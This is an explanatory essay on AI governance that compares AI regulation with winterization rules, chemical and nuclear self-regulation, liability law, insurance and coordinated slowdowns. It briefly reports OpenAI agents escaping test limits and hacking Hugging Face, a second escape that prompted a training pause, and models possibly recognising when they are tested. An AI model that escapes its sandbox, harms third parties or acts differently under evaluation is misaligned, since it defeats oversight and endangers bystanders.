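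Whether the state laws last depends partly on Congress, which has not passed its own law on frontier AI. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

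### Where the comparison with winterization is weak

In 2011 investigators could tell plant owners exactly what to do. Heat tracing, insulation and windbreaks were old technologies, and an owner could measure whether a cable was producing enough heat. AI developers have no equivalent checklist for making a model safe. Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could automate research tasks no longer help much because the models now score near the top, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, as a limit of its assessment, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, a problem that does not arise when inspecting plant equipment.

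A Texas planner in 2020 could also count two cold-weather blackouts in 32 years and look up how cold it had been. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened. There have been smaller warnings, such as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). California's and New York's reporting duties should produce a fuller record of such events.

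When no one knows how to fix a problem, a detailed rule could lock in poor practice. Between its February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If a legislature had written the February thresholds into law, developers would have had to keep measuring themselves against limits that Anthropic no longer thought right. A rule requiring a particular test could also become useless once models learned to pass it.

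The unsettled science of AI safety is a strong reason not to write technical limits into a statute, but a much weaker reason to reject the rest of what Texas adopted. Inspectors can check whether a filter is switched on, and a regulator can fine a company for a false report, before anyone has solved AI safety. Flexible targets also create a problem, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to fix a bad measure or to avoid an inconvenient one. FERC had to approve each version of the federal winterization standard, and it made NERC remove the exemption based on cost. An AI regulator could similarly let companies propose their own thresholds but require approval before they loosen them.

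The politics of AI regulation also differ from those of winterization. Luminant argued against the rule that would have made it study its own plants, and many utilities opposed a federal standard. According to White, Amodei has asked for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A developer can want a law because it would also bind competitors, which reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A rule with some industry support is more likely to pass than one the whole industry opposes. That support does not settle what the rule should contain, as the leaked bill shows, and a company that favours regulation may still withhold the evidence legislators need to write it.

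### Responsible Care and the nuclear inspectors

Two other industries set up voluntary schemes after disasters. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers launched a program called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the early years they reported their own progress, and the association did not require outside inspections.

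King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of chemical companies in the voluntary Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the program sped up members' improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-member plants.

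The same two economists found that the program worked much better on accidents, reducing them by more than two thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The codes may have helped companies do what was already in their interest. Winterization fell between these two cases, because a frozen plant lost sales for its owner but did far more harm to the public.

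The nuclear industry's scheme worked better. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, US reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's own insurer takes the grades into account. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the decline wasn't all due to INPO.

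Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that owners cooperated because an accident at one badly run reactor could have turned the public against all of them. Even so, INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a harsh letter, and the chief executive soon left. The utility made serious changes only after a regulator with the power to close the plant had stepped in.

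INPO does not publish its grades, much as Anthropic withheld METR's evidence. But its findings reach people who can act on them, including competitors' chief executives, the insurer and NRC staff. Granting Byrne's request for a confidential copy would give a parliamentary committee similar access to the evidence on Anthropic, though the committee cannot fine the company or order it to slow down.

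## Who would pay for a catastrophic AI failure

A Texas generator whose plant froze lost some sales, while the people who lost heat and power bore most of the harm. AI developers also bear the losses from some of their failures and leave the public to bear the losses from others, depending mostly on whom a failure hurts and how often it happens.

### Failures that customers notice

Chatbots often present invented claims as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Customers see these mistakes and can switch to a rival. Courts sometimes also order compensation. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the company that solves hallucination to gain a large advantage, because unreliable models keep businesses from using AI for important work. Competition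 therefore gives developers a good reason to prevent frequent accidents that hurt their customers.

Pressure from customers gives AI developers much less reason to prevent rare disasters than to fix frequent errors. Suppose a model's errors cost its customers $120 million a year. A disaster that costs $120 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has the same expected cost. Customers would notice the errors within weeks. But there is about a 99 percent chance that no disaster would happen in ten years, so buyers could not tell a careless developer from a careful one.

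The victims of a disaster may also not be customers. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a bystander. Someone who falls ill because a criminal used a model to make a weapon can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

Trout offers some evidence that developers neglect this kind of risk. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 percent wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the share was still 70 percent, but fewer people chose "much more". This evidence is weak because the survey measured opinions in 2023, not company spending. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from wider concern about these risks.

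### The judgment-proof formula for AI developers

The formula for the judgment-proof problem includes harm only up to the value of the owner's assets. An AI developer's shareholders can lose at most the company's market value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. The table compares it with a company worth $60 billion, Anthropic's value in early 2025, and one worth $6 billion, the value of the French developer Mistral that year. Both 2025 figures come from Trout.

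In this example, a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, so its yearly value is 1/1,000 of the loss it might prevent.

| Harm from the disaster | Value to society | Value to a $1.75 trillion company | Value to a $60 billion company | Value to a $6 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $6 million |
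| $130 billion | $130 million | $130 million | $60 million | $6 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $60 million | $6 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.75 billion | $60 million | $6 million |

The $130 billion row matches the highest estimate that the Dallas Fed cited for the 2021 Texas storm. At that level, society and the largest company would pay for a safeguard costing $100 million a year, but the two smaller companies would not. A company the size of Anthropic would have less incentive than society to pay for safeguards only when the harm exceeds $1.75 trillion. It would then turn down a $2 billion safeguard, such as a long delay to a release, that was worth $10 billion to everyone else.

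Victims could go unpaid even if the harm were far smaller than a company's market value, because that value rests on future profits, which a disaster could destroy. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. To pay more, it would have to sell assets or new shares just as investors were leaving. Trout points out that the assets of AI startups are mostly ideas and staff, and that staff can leave easily because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

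A developer could also lose value without losing a lawsuit. Let R be the loss from damage to its reputation, and d the share of the harm that a court would make it pay. The developer's cost is then:

c + p × min(d × H + R, A)

If a disaster drove away most of Anthropic's customers, R alone could approach A, and its shareholders would lose nearly everything whatever the courts decided. This gives them a real incentive to prevent one, which has grown about 29-fold since early 2025. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a sudden $20 billion liability while many startups could not, and concluded that limited assets were not the industry's main problem.

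But reputation only works if people can trace the harm to the company. If nobody can tell which model helped design a weapon, both d and R are close to zero, and so is the developer's incentive. A small company also can't lose more from a damaged reputation than the company is worth.

### What the law would let victims recover

Congress has passed no law on who pays when an AI system causes harm, so victims would mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that this may be difficult because AI agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer might also blame a user who "jailbroke" the model by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. To succeed, the developer would have to identify the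 user, prove the jailbreak and possibly show that its safeguards were adequate.

Victims of the Texas blackouts lost their claims against generators because the courts found that the generators owed no duty to the public. According to the same paper, AI developers probably owe a duty to their customers and may owe one to third parties, but there is less agreement on what a careful developer does. To decide whether a developer was careful, a court could compare its conduct with emerging industry standards for testing and outside audits.

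In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help victims who have no access to the developer's records.

Product liability is also uncertain. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in a model state bill that courts have applied it inconsistently to software and that developers use contracts to push liability onto the businesses that build on their models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes one such group, startups that sell automated legal help. A startup can serve thousands of people at little cost, and one systematic error could harm them all, but its assets might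 cover only a fraction of the damage. A contract that moves liability from a large developer to such a startup may leave the victims with nobody who can pay.

Some scholars want strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already holds people strictly liable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. According to its summary, victims could also sue in class actions, developers could not force them into arbitration, and contracts shifting a developer's liability to others would be void.

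Strict liability would raise d towards 1, but it would not change A. Weil has also proposed punitive damages, which would make developers pay extra when a small accident could easily have been a disaster. According to a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, developers should likewise be held responsible for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely.

Suppose a fault causes one $1 trillion disaster for every thousand small accidents. A company worth $6 billion could pay at most $6 billion of the disaster's cost. If courts added about $1 billion to the damages for each small accident, the company would on average face the full cost, in amounts it could pay one at a time. But a court would have to estimate how close each accident came to a disaster, and the added damages would not help if the disaster came first.

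In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as hacking a bystander (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Jacobs said the bill was "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

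The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, is among those calling for a new one, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### Whether liability would chill useful work

Critics of these proposals fear that liability would spread too far. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how US liability law became the most expansive in the world without any legislature voting on it, and how it had consequences its designers did not intend. The commentary for the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so models that do more good than harm would still be worth building.

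That reply leaves out the benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 billion, gives users $50 billion in benefits and causes $12 billion in expected harm. Society gains $48 billion, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses $2 billion and may not release the model. This could happen with a medical model that helped cure many people. The objection is weaker if liability is limited to catastrophes, because most useful products would rarely face a claim.

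Another post for the Institute for Law & AI makes a practical case for liability. Legislators can make developers pay for harm without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks the risk is tiny should expect the rule to cost it very little.

### What insurers cover

Trout found in 2025 that brokers expected existing business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from hallucinations and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in favor of the policyholder.

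Insurers have since begun to exclude AI explicitly. In August 2026, the trade press reported growing interest in exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). A think tank found that insurers were divided, with no clear standard, and that many policies still didn't address AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

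Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before these exclusions. Trout writes that policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for each error. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim makes one mistake that leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

Insurers could not cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage. All US property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all the money they keep for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

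### Compulsory insurance and public backstops

An insurer that stands to lose billions has a reason to check how careful its customer is. It can inspect the company, charge more for risky practices or refuse cover. But insurance also gives the customer less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, so it reduces accidents only when the insurer's checks outweigh that effect.

The legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz, whose work Trout discusses, point to insurers that charged too little to win business or encouraged customers to comply only superficially. To avoid these problems, Trout proposes requiring only a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, all with one specialized insurer. Ideally, this would be a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Without rivals, the insurer would have no reason to cut prices or relax its checks. Trout would also bar a developer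 from relying solely on an insurer it owns itself, because no outsider would then examine the developer.

The mutual resembles INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, but with money at stake. A company the size of Anthropic would benefit mainly from the inspections, since $20 billion of cover is little more than 1 percent of the company's worth.

The nuclear industry also shows how to divide losses that no insurer can cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a US reactor accident, the nuclear industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI and credits the act with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. Because nuclear companies share the second layer of losses, each has a reason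 to care how safely its competitors work.

Copying the nuclear amounts would be bad for the public, because the private layers would pay only 1.35 percent of a $1 trillion loss. AI developers could cover much more than reactor owners do. An earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), recommended strict liability for AI developers but with a limit, as for nuclear operators. Any limit below a developer's assets would create by law the same gap between losses and what developers pay that the judgment-proof problem creates.

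For losses beyond any limit, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a yearly fee based on their risk. Experts, including the developers' own staff, would each estimate that risk and predict the others' answers. To encourage honesty, a scoring rule would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research.

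The main objection to all these schemes is that nobody can price a loss without a record of past events, and AI has had no catastrophe. Four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, is statistically consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from zero to 53 percent. Models are also changing so fast that those years are a poor guide to the next one.

Trout replies that insurers have found ways to price cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. But nuclear engineers could calculate how a reactor might fail from the known behavior of its parts, and AI developers have no comparable method. Surveys of experts are a weak substitute, since METR found that AI company staff give unreliable answers about their own productivity. Still, charging developers nothing is almost certainly charging too little. A rough fee could do some good if the government adjusted it as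 evidence came in.

### Slowing down alone or together

Full liability might still not persuade a developer to slow down. Imagine two large developers that each have a 2 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster at full speed, and half that chance at a slower pace. Slowing down saves a developer $1 billion a year in expected liability. If it slows down alone, it loses $5 billion in profit to its rival. If both slow down, customers have no faster rival to switch to, and each developer loses only $500 million.

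| | Expected liability saved | Profit lost | Net result for each developer that slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slows down alone | $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion worse off |
| Both slow down | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion better off |

Although the figures are invented, AI companies do face this pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

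Developers that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation on a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

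The plaintiffs have a difficult case because public statements of support are not obviously a binding deal. But the suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies that privately discuss a slowdown may have to hand over their notes. Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks or "at least enable" them.

According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A common rule would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not making a private deal with its rivals. It would also put both developers in the second row of the table. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing body called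 CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Such a rule has limits, since most of the draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and a US rule would not bind developers in other countries. Small developers might also resist it. In the example, a company worth $6 billion saves only $6 million a year by slowing down, so it would gain from a common rule only if slowing down cost it less than that.

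AI companies do sometimes pause training even when their competitors don't. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A pause to fix a known fault is much easier to justify to investors than a slowdown to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

The people who run AI companies also have a personal stake, because a large enough disaster would harm them and their families. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Trout doubts that money matters much to these leaders compared with that danger, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Texas plant owners had no comparable stake, since a frozen plant rarely endangered them.

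But a leader who thinks the technology will decide humanity's future may keep racing to stop a less careful rival from building it first. Personal fear also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them releases it, which puts everyone at risk even if the other four are cautious.
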